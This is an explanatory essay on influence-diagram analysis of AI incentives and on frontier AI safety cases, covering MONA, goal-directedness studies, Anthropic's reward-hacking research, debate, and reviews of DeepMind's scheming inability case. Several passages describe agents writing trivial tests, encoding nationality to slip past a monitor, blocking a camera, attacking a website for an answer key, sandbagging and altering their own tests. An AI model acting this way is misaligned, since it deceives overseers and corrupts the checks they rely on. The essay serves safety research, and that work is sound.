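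These odds are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), also acknowledges that the model omits how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them. The original post warns that early steps in training may determine which later ones are possible, which a single graph would miss. The approach is more useful for listing candidate value nodes than for choosing among them. A developer could draw an incentive diagram for each candidate and check whether the safety claim holds in every diagram.

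### MONA and the removal of an incentive

Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by running experiments in which they change the reward and observe what training produces. The clearest example is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that introduced myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps.

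Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn to set up a later reward. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer can approve actions that seem useful for the future, but shouldn't base the approval on what actually happens next.

In the influence diagram for ordinary training, a path runs from the current action through the current and later states to later rewards, which all count as utility. In MONA, later rewards don't count when training adjusts the current action, so no path to utility passes through the later states. By the directed-path test, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on those states. It still has one on the current state and on the approval, so it could gain by misleading the overseer.

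The diagram's contribution was modest. Farquhar and colleagues first make the argument in words, drawing on earlier proposals for training agents by approval, and then use the diagram to formalise it in a short proof. They could have designed the experiments without the diagram, so the results test the incentive argument more than the value of expressing it as a diagram.

#### Writing the tests for one's own code

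In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests from a description of a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini could therefore make the coding easier by writing correct tests that were too simple.

Suppose thorough tests and simple tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the agent's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the simple ones. In the real environment, the test-writing score had a tenth of the weight of the coding score, so under ordinary training the total reward is 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 for thorough tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 for simple ones. Under MONA, the reward for writing either kind is 0.09, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over the other.

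The results matched the prediction. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced agents that earned high measured reward by writing simple tests, but their code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA's agents earned less measured reward and wrote better code. Both kinds of agent tried the cheating strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

#### Loans and nationality

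The second environment used the same language model to assess invented loan applications. The agent first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

Agents trained the ordinary way scored higher than they could have without using nationality, yet hardly ever triggered the monitor. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality on each application, which greatly reduced these agents' scores. The same change made no difference to agents trained with MONA, whose scores were about as high as an agent could get while ignoring nationality.

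In this experiment, the team once reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so that agents gained by mentioning nationality. An optimal agent would have mentioned it openly, but the ordinary agents kept concealing it, probably because the model had tended not to mention nationality even before this training. Their habits mattered more than the incentive, as Turner's argument would suggest.

#### Blocking the camera

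The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera was supposed to end the episode after one box, but the agent could block its view and push in a second. If the intended route takes 10 moves and the blocking route takes 30, the agent earns 0.9 for the intended route and 1.7 for the blocking route. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but MONA's agents did not.

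This result is weaker evidence about training because, in the main version, the researchers calculated the best policy directly instead of training a neural network. The outcome mostly confirms that their calculations were correct. The experiment still helped show how good the overseer's foresight has to be. Even when the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval, some planning horizons gave good performance without any cheating.

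#### Where the predictions ran out

The incentive argument also implies that cheating can return if approval depends on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model make the lending decision and using the result as approval. This created a new path from the summary, through the copy's decision, to the reward. Agents soon learned to pass nationality to the copy, even though they were still trained on one step at a time.

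Real overseers will be tempted to look at outcomes, because outcomes improve their judgments. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of approval methods, from predicting an action's usefulness to watching the whole episode and scoring the result. The latter is ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) warns that MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes.

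Another prediction failed in an auction environment that the researchers left out of the main paper. Two agents bid against each other repeatedly, and each had the higher spending limit in half of the auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. If the limits are $10 and $6, for example, the winner gains about $4 by bidding normally but almost $10 if the other agent stands aside. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, and their rewards rose when they did, but they always returned to normal bidding. The researchers blame the difficulty of training two agents over long episodes. That is plausible, but it also means that a large available gain wasn't enough to predict what the agents would learn.

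MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, partly because it may keep an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. It also can't remove aims that a model acquired in some other way. In Mallen and Shlegeris's model, supervising the process instead of the outcome doesn't make training less favourable to schemers, since a schemer will do whatever the overseer approves of. The experiments are therefore good evidence that removing an incentive can stop training from teaching a particular trick, but much weaker evidence about a model that already has a reason to use it.

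### How consistently models pursue the goal they are given

An incentive analysis can also fail because a model doesn't try hard enough. This is difficult to measure, since a model that fails at a task might instead lack the ability to do it. To separate the two, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first tests what an agent can do, then changes its environment in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required intermediate goals. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. An incentive diagram would normally leave such cues out, because they don't affect the agent's utility.

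An earlier study had turned the distinction between effort and ability into a formula. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score at full ability − random score).

The score a model would get if it used its full ability was estimated by testing each part of a task separately. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average of 15 cm, the model's measuring skills should get it to 18 cm, and it actually reaches 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random choice. A model with poor measuring skills can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

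The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging ten measurements of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from 0.8 cm to about 0.25 cm. The models took many measurements when their only task was to estimate a block's height, but every model took significantly fewer when it needed the heights to build a tower, and most built worse towers as a result. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it didn't take any. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm.

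The models didn't take more measurements, even though more would have helped and they had the skill to use them. This amounts to a failed prediction about the value of information. Telling a model to try harder improved its results but didn't bring them up to the level its abilities allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

The researchers tested these models in March and April 2025, and current systems are far more capable. They also measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that stopped measuring early might have been pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short. If so, the researchers had the wrong value node, and the model wasn't slacking when it stopped early.

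An incentive still isn't safe to ignore when a developer finds that a model doesn't act on it. That finding is about the model tested, and a more persistent successor could act on the same incentive even if the diagram doesn't change.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Training can also teach a model more than the behaviour it rewards. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a 2026 study by Anthropic researchers, describes Hacker-Opus, a model they trained to exploit its rewards. In simulations of recent cybersecurity incidents, it took part in unauthorised attacks, including one on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to obtain an answer key. The version from before the reward-hacking training never made such attacks. Ordinary alignment evaluations showed little sign of a problem with Hacker-Opus.

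A diagram could explain the attack on Hugging Face, since having the answers raises the score, but only if the analyst included a website outside the task as something the model could affect. Someone who drew only the task and its tests would have concluded that the model had no incentive to attack anyone.

Anthropic has had to deal with the problem outside experiments. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, it acknowledged that its pre-release checks hadn't revealed misalignment this severe (Anthropic, 2026). It has since added tests for these behaviours and renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misconduct. The work on training environments is a practical form of incentive analysis, even if it involves no diagrams.

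Some misbehaviour is harder to explain as a way of getting reward. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported giving a model knowledge of ways to exploit rewards, then training it in real coding environments where some of those exploits worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage, which hadn't earned it any reward. After further safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some other settings. A diagram of the coding environment would have predicted the cheating but not the other misbehaviour.

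How far cheating spreads seems to depend on how the model learns it. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, without the preparatory documents. It sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but it didn't become more broadly misaligned. But Højmark and colleagues found that reward-hacking training made an open model, gpt-oss-120b, much more sensitive to graders' apparent preferences. Before the training, its behaviour shifted towards those preferences by an average of 33 percentage points; afterwards, the average shift was 86 points.

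These results are compatible. A model can come to pursue reward more strongly without becoming hostile to people, and MacDiarmid's model may have learned from the preparatory documents to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. Changing the instructions to permit cheating can reduce its spread to other bad behaviour, which fits that explanation. The incentives would be the same whether or not the instructions permitted cheating, so an incentive diagram wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

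### Deriving the diagram from experiments

So far, the analyst has guessed the diagram and then checked the behaviour. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made the first formal proposal for inferring the diagram from the behaviour. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

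Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3.

The experimenter can then change a mechanism, which is the rule that determines one of the quantities. If the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left. It will also learn to go left if the cheese is usually on the right but the ice usually sends it the wrong way. These changes in policy show that the mouse's choice is a decision. To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter can make the cheese equally easy to get from either square. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice,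 which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that a systematic set of such experiments recovers the correct diagram, assuming mainly that agents optimise under every change and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. For example, if the experimenter doesn't record the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its aim.

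#### One recommender, two diagrams

*Agent Incentives* proposed rewarding recommender systems for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions, but the method exposed a problem with this remedy.

In the earlier example of cats and pandas, five cat posts earn 0.97 predicted clicks. The prediction for five panda posts depends on whether the company built its model from past users' full click histories, which reflect changed opinions, or from only each user's first click.

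| How users respond to panda posts | Model built from full click histories | Model built from each user's first click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They come to love pandas | predicts 2.00, so the system shows pandas | predicts 0.66, so the system shows cats |
| Their tastes stay the same | predicts 0.66, so the system shows cats | predicts 0.66, so the system shows cats |

In the first design, changing how users form opinions changes the recommender's policy once the company rebuilds the model and retrains the system. A diagram that includes the mechanisms shows why, with one arrow from how users form opinions to how the system predicts clicks and another from there to its policy. The ordinary diagram has no such path and makes the system look safe. In the second design, the policy stays the same and the two diagrams agree.

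Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only if nothing else in the diagram changes the mechanisms outside the agent's decisions. Tom Everitt was an author of both papers, so one of the method's developers is correcting it. The condition is hard to meet because companies routinely rebuild their reward models using data that their systems have influenced.

The experiments are difficult to run on a large AI system. A trained policy that no longer learns won't adapt to a new environment, so Kenton and colleagues usually count the training process as part of the agent. Testing each mechanism could then require retraining the system. Højmark and colleagues' method approximates this by changing what a model believes about the grader, without repeating the whole training run. It can help identify what belongs in the value node, but one such test doesn't recover the other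 arrows.

### What would count as a failed prediction

Researchers have tested the claim that training on a particular reward encourages a particular behaviour. MONA's results support it in short tasks built to contain a known trick. None of these experiments tests the claim a developer would most like to make, that a capable agent working for days in the real world gains nothing by interfering with its monitoring. Researchers can't check such an agent against a complete list of the tricks available to it, and several systems may be adapting to each other at once.

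A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, so the graphical test hasn't failed if a model ignores the path, as in the auctions. But if training makes a behaviour more common when the diagram has no path for it, something in the analysis is wrong. Suppose a model disables a log in 1% of trials before training and in 15% afterwards, although the diagram has no path from the log to the reward. The diagram may be missing an arrow, the model may be pursuing something other than the reward, or it may have picked up the behaviour from training on a different task.

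A developer can make that result informative by recording the prediction and the starting rate before training. Otherwise, the developer could easily add the missing arrow afterwards and say the diagram had implied the behaviour all along.

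## What do AI safety cases demand of an argument about incentives?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Even if a developer correctly predicts that training won't make a model more likely to disable its logs, it takes several more steps to show that the model is safe to use. A safety case is one way to set out those steps.

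A safety case starts with a top-level claim, for instance that a coding agent won't cause a serious security breach inside the company over the next three months. The developer breaks this into smaller claims and explains why together they establish it. The smallest claims rest on evidence, such as a test result, a proof or a record of past use. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. One defeater might be that the agent can use a tool the developer forgot about. The developer must either answer each defeater or justify accepting it as a remaining risk.

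People tend to leave the argument out of safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three researchers at the University of York, criticises an AI safety case template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without any explanation of why the evidence is enough. A developer could easily do the same with an incentive model by using a proof that no path runs from the log to the reward as direct support for the claim that the trained model won't tamper with its log. The argument needs at least three more claims: that the diagram has all the relevant arrows, that the trained model pursues what the value node contains, and that nothing else, such as habit, will lead it to tamper.

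### Unable, prevented or unwilling

AI safety cases mostly use three kinds of argument: that the system couldn't cause the harm even if it tried (an inability argument), that safeguards would stop it (a control argument), and that it wouldn't try. An incentive model could help with the third.

Developers can test inability by eliciting a model's best performance, and control by having people attack the safeguards, but they have no comparable test for willingness. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) wrote that they knew of no evaluation that could positively guarantee that a model is disposed to behave as intended. Evaluations can only reveal cases where it isn't. Pistillo and Stix compare this to a background check, which looks for reasons to distrust someone. An incentive proof is attractive because it gives a positive reason to expect good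 behaviour.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence in a similar way. It proposes that companies report on the models their own staff use under the headings detectives apply to a suspect: means, motive and opportunity. The table matches the paper's main indicators of AI misbehaviour to the three kinds of argument.

| Factor | Evidence to report | Argument it bears on |
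| --- | --- | --- |
| Means | Tests of research, software and covert reasoning ability; the model's real contribution to research | Unable |
| Motive | "Honeypot" tests, reward hacking incidents, studies of the model's internals, logs of misbehaviour | Unwilling |
| Opportunity | What the model may access, monitoring, security tests, tests of the safeguards | Prevented |

A honeypot test gives the model a tempting chance to misbehave. Like the other listed evidence on motive, it concerns what a particular model did or what researchers found inside it. The list doesn't include a formal incentive model. Reward hacking incidents are the closest thing to one, since each identifies something that training rewarded by mistake.

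Delaney and colleagues treat harm as requiring means, motive and opportunity, so a developer needs to rule out only one. If it can't rule out any, multiplying their separate probabilities gives the right risk only if the factors are independent. But a model with the skill to do serious damage is probably also better at evading monitors. If each factor has a probability of 10%, treating them as independent gives a risk of one in a thousand. If a model with both the means and the motive would instead find an opportunity half the time, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in two hundred.

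### What developers do in late 2026

OpenAI has gone furthest in announcing safety cases as a routine requirement. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

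The September guidelines include some practical incentive analysis. According to a Chinese press report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI uses AI agents to find and repair training environments where a model could score well by cheating. It also tracks whether models recognise tests and behave differently in them. The safety case has to cover the model's containment and live monitoring as well as its training.

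OpenAI has also built disagreement into the process. A second team member looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The heads of research and safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If someone finds a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company pauses all affected training. The dissent review resembles SmithKline Beecham's practice of having colleagues review a project before anyone argued over its budget. The dissenter still works for the company that wants to train the model, but auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the case for themselves.

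The law requires less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Developers must also report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the developer's plan. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the same outline, covering models released to the public and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight.

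Internal use matters because it begins before a model is announced. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and the independent evaluator METR reviewed the one on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Google DeepMind cited its scheming inability case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

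### How the DeepMind case came apart

DeepMind's case avoids the question of motive by assuming the worst. It argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, on two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
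2. Gemini lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months checking the premises.

DeepMind argued that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would have to be stealthier than nearly all of them to cause it. The paper labelled its support for this claim as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph containing an intuitive analogy.

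They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks.

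CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss doesn't meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Both events were accidents, and a saboteur might have to hide a change that an honest engineer would submit openly. But if ordinary checks can miss a catastrophic mistake that nobody is hiding, a saboteur may not need to be as skilled as the best humans to get a harmful change past them.

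The claim that severe harm requires situational awareness also had weak support. DeepMind's sources suggested that awareness matters by degrees, not that "basic" awareness is the threshold for severe harm.

DeepMind supported the second premise with tests. The reviewers thought these gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. The tests covered a narrow range, and the model might have more tools or accumulated context in real use. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The case was designed not to depend on the model's motives, but this objection makes them relevant, because a failed test is evidence of inability only if the model was trying. The developer therefore needs some reason to believe that the model had nothing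 to gain by failing.

The headline claim was also much broader than the argument. Most of the paper is about harm through scheming, but the claim covered severe harm of any kind, which read literally includes misuse and honest mistakes. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent harm whatever its cause. In that case the argument depends on control as much as on inability, but the paper said little about what the oversight consisted of. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

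A claim can also cover a longer period than its argument supports. DeepMind expected the case to hold for Gemini's immediate successors within four months. During that time, the reviewers note, the company would be working to improve planning, creativity and awareness, which make a model more useful but could also invalidate the case.

Some of the criticism may be too harsh for the kind of document the safety case was. The reviewers deliberately set out to show that the system wasn't safe, and had little contact with DeepMind beyond clarifying the headline claim and inviting comments on a draft. They couldn't tell whether the company had relied on the case when it released Gemini or had written it as exploratory research, which wouldn't need the full hazard analysis that an airliner does. But the unsupported premise about human employees would be a problem in either kind of document.

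### Making honesty the winning strategy

Two other recent arguments do rest on incentives. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it by reporting false results. The agent's work may be too difficult for people to check directly. The paper proposes training the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and the one that a judge picks as the winner gets the reward.

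Debate could reward honesty even when the judge can't do the work, such as adding up 1,024 numbers. One debater states a total, and the other disputes it. The first then has to state a total for each half of the list. If the overall total was false, at least one of the half totals must be false too, or they won't add up to it. The opponent picks a half with a false total, and the debaters divide that half in the same way. After ten rounds they are down to a single number, which the judge can look up. A debater who states the true total can therefore always defend it, but one who states a false total will lose to a competent opponent.

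In theory, debate can settle problems much harder than addition. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed in 2018 that, with optimal debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could correctly settle any problem in PSPACE. This very large class contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though some may take an astronomically long time.

Buhl and colleagues need four claims to get from this to a safe agent:

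- Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game means being mostly honest.
- The agent won't become much less honest during deployment.
- The deployment can tolerate some errors.

The theory supports only the second, and only when its assumptions hold. A dishonest debater might make an argument with a thousand plausible steps and one flaw that neither side can find. An opponent who challenges one step at random would have a one in a thousand chance of exposing it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and have designed newer forms of debate that avoid it under further assumptions. Human judges also make mistakes, and an agent trained to win can learn to exploit them.

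The first claim depends on what the agent explores during training, since it might keep a bad habit by never trying the alternatives, deliberately or not. The sketch therefore requires guarantees about exploration, which nobody yet knows how to give for a large language model. To support the third claim, the developer would keep training the agent through debate while it is in use.

The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. An agent that answers honestly 99% of the time still gives about ten false answers in every thousand. That may be acceptable if sabotaging a research programme takes many false results, but not if a single answer could do as much damage as CrowdStrike's update. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch as a list of problems that researchers must solve before the argument is convincing.

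### Giving a predictor nothing to gain

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to remove the incentive to deceive instead of outweighing it. The proposed system, the Scientist AI Predictor, answers questions by giving the probability that a statement is true. The paper calls it disinterested because its training gives it no stake in the consequences of its answers.

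The first step is to change the data, because a language model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, such as the wish to stay alive. The Predictor's data would instead record most text as something a particular source said on a particular date, so "I don't want to die" becomes evidence about the person who wrote it. The data would use plain factual statements only for things like direct measurements and proofs, and for hypotheses whose truth the Predictor has to estimate.

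The second step is to train the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same starting assumptions and data. Bengio and colleagues require this training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that the effects of the Predictor's deployed answers must not influence its training or which Predictor is used next. In an influence diagram, no path would run from an answer, through the world, to the training objective, so the Predictor would have no instrumental control incentive on anything its answers could change. A developer who favoured Predictors whose answers had led to fewer accidents would break this requirement, despite good intentions, because they would be selecting for the ability to steer events.

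A Predictor could still be dangerous by accident, and the paper's main theorem addresses that possibility. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and log-odds are their logarithm.) If the increase exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the answer. Suppose the harm has a 0.1% chance if the answer is withheld. A threshold of ln 2 lets the odds double, so the system can release the answer only if it estimates that the chance of harm would then be no more than about 0.2%.

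A Predictor could therefore cause the harm only by underestimating it in a coordinated way across many questions. According to the theorem, training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor if dangerous Predictors are rare among those that fit the training objective equally well and the training process does not favour them much.

Suppose the harm requires 20 underestimates, each with an independent one in ten chance of occurring. Only one Predictor in 10²⁰ would make all of them, and training would have to favour such Predictors by a factor of about 10¹⁸ for one to have even a 1% chance of emerging. But if a single flaw could cause all 20 errors, and one Predictor in a hundred had that flaw, the chance would be 1% even if training did not favour such Predictors at all. Norway's oil forecasters mostly erred in the same direction without anyone coordinating their errors field by field.

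Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous Predictors to be rare because only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns of answers would produce a particular harm. This is plausible for elaborate schemes but less convincing for harms that could follow from one general blind spot. A safety case would have to show which kind of harm it addresses.

The paper also states limits to its guarantee. The guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior, so an honest Predictor can miss a hazard if the data doesn't contain enough information to recognise it. The guarantee doesn't cover misuse or harm from uncoordinated mistakes, and it doesn't prevent someone from building an agent around the Predictor. The paper specifies what converting text into sourced claims has to achieve, but offers no finished algorithm for doing it.

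Keeping training free of consequences would also be commercially awkward. A company that chooses its next model based on how customers responded to the last one breaks this rule, even if it never trains on their responses directly.

The two arguments rest on opposite assumptions about training. Debate works only if training searches well enough to find honest play and punish dishonest play, while the Predictor is safe only if training doesn't find the rare dangerous solutions. Evidence that a training method is a powerful optimiser would therefore support the argument for debate, but it could count against the argument for the Predictor if anything in the process happened to reward steering.

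### When a safety case becomes paperwork

Safety cases have failed even when the hazard was simpler. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft already had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that it had missed the probable cause, leaking fuel reaching a very hot air duct. About 40% of the hazards in the safety case had been left open and another 30% unclassified. Most of the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

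An AI developer could make the same mistake with an incentive diagram. If everyone believes the model is well behaved, nobody has much reason to look for a missing arrow, and a formal proof makes the document look more thorough than it is.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls this "paper safety" and sees a risk of it in AI, because most AI safety cases focus on the decision to deploy. An aircraft's safety depends on careful engineering decisions throughout its design, as well as on tests. A safety case should likewise begin with development and continue until the system goes out of use. Developers should keep a log of hazards, try to eliminate each one before settling for reducing it, and name someone responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

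This suggests that incentive models are more useful for designing training than as a proof added just before release. If a diagram drawn before training shows that the environment rewards the model for tampering with its tests, the developer can change the environment and eliminate the hazard. A developer who draws the same diagram after training finds out only that the model may already have learned to tamper. The York researchers specifically say that a safety case should address how far current training encourages deception.

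The paper cites Ryan Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers would do better to concentrate on gathering evidence. The York researchers reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development. That fairly describes good practice, but the Nimrod's safety case fell short of it even though the industry that produced it already knew what good practice was.

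Someone can know the format of a safety case without understanding the system, and AI can now write a document that looks coherent without anyone having understood it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) therefore want decision makers to demonstrate their own understanding. The person approving a system would have to explain, challenge and revise the safety case, use it to reason and make predictions, and state what they don't understand and whether it matters. For example, a manager who understood an incentive diagram could predict which change to the product would add a dangerous arrow.

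The method also includes questions about what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods, simplifications that are false but "true enough" for the purpose. Every incentive diagram contains some. A diagram of a coding agent that leaves out the internet may be true enough while the agent works in a sealed environment, but badly wrong once someone gives it a web browser. The safety case should list these simplifications and what would make each one inadequate.

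Barrett and colleagues tried this on a hypothetical robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They started from DeepMind's scheming case but later withdrew the premise about oversight that they had taken from it. They found the search for simplifications one of the most valuable additions to current practice. They designed the tests of a decision maker's understanding but haven't yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows whether a busy executive would pass, or whether passing would lead to better decisions.

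### Putting a number on the argument

A decision maker might reasonably ask how confident to be in the top-level claim. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate this from the confidence in each part of the argument, often using Bayesian networks. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of these proposals in 2017. Proponents had usually supported their method with one example in which it gave a plausible answer, but Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible answers, sometimes after only small changes to the proponents' own examples. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether a critical system was safe.

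A reasonable-looking formula for combining confidence levels can give the wrong answer. Suppose a claim about incentives needs three things to be true, and the developer is 95% confident that the diagram is complete, 95% confident that the proof is correct and 10% confident that the model pursues the objective in the value node. Averaging gives 67%, but the argument can't justify more than 10% confidence because the conclusion needs all three. Multiplying stays within that limit but assumes the three judgments are independent, which is wrong if they share a source of doubt.

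Advocates of quantified confidence include Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method that the reviewers of DeepMind's case used. They reply that an analyst should first make the argument logically valid and deal with the defeaters, and only then assess how strongly the evidence supports it. A confidence score can't make up for a missing premise, but once the premises are in place, it can help the analyst find the remaining doubt. This approach answers the example with the average, because a valid argument would make clear that all three parts are necessary. It doesn't provide the record Graydon and Holloway asked for, which would show that arguments with high scores are right more often.

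The reviewers of DeepMind's case, Bloomfield among them, followed this advice and declined to calculate an overall confidence because too many defeaters remained. Two of them tried weighing the evidence by estimating how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the exercise made them examine the evidence from new angles, but that its outputs weren't directly useful because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much to count as separate pieces of evidence. The main disagreement was over whether the tests measured the right abilities, so the reviewers reported their judgments in words such as "moderate" and "weak".

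## How should a developer build and test an incentive model?

Suppose a developer wants to claim in its safety case that a coding agent has no incentive to alter the tests that score its work. The developer can estimate how strong the incentive is or try to remove it. The agent and numbers below are invented.

### An agent that could alter its tests

In training, the agent earns 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Honest work passes with probability 0.6, so it earns 0.6 on average. If the agent alters the tests, it always passes unless a monitor detects the change. Detection happens with probability d and costs the agent 1. Altering the tests therefore earns an average of

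(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d.

This beats honest work when 1 − 2d is above 0.6, which means when d is below 0.2.

The developer asks experts to estimate d, and they give a P10 of 0.25 and a P90 of 0.7. An incentive to tamper exists only if d is below 0.2, so the developer reports in the safety case that the chance of such an incentive is under 10%.

That figure depends on the experts' P10 being right. If estimates of d were as bad as the Norwegian oil forecasts scored by Nesvold and Bratvold and by Bratvold and colleagues, the chance that d is below 0.25 would be roughly 40% to 60%. If those values were spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, four-fifths of them would be below 0.2, so the chance of an incentive would be 32% to 48%.

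Nobody knows whether monitoring experts are as optimistic as oil engineers. But a developer hopes for a high d just as an oil company hopes for high production, and this developer has no record showing that its experts' estimates are more accurate.

Even good calibration wouldn't be enough, because the model uses averages and the agent may be able to tell cases apart. Suppose honest work passes 80% of the time on three-quarters of the tasks and never on the rest, so the average is still 0.6. If d is 0.4, altering the tests earns 0.2, which is less than the honest average, so the model shows no incentive to cheat. But an agent that recognises the impossible tasks would earn 0.2 on them by cheating and nothing by working honestly. The diagram is missing an information arrow from task difficulty to the agent's decision.

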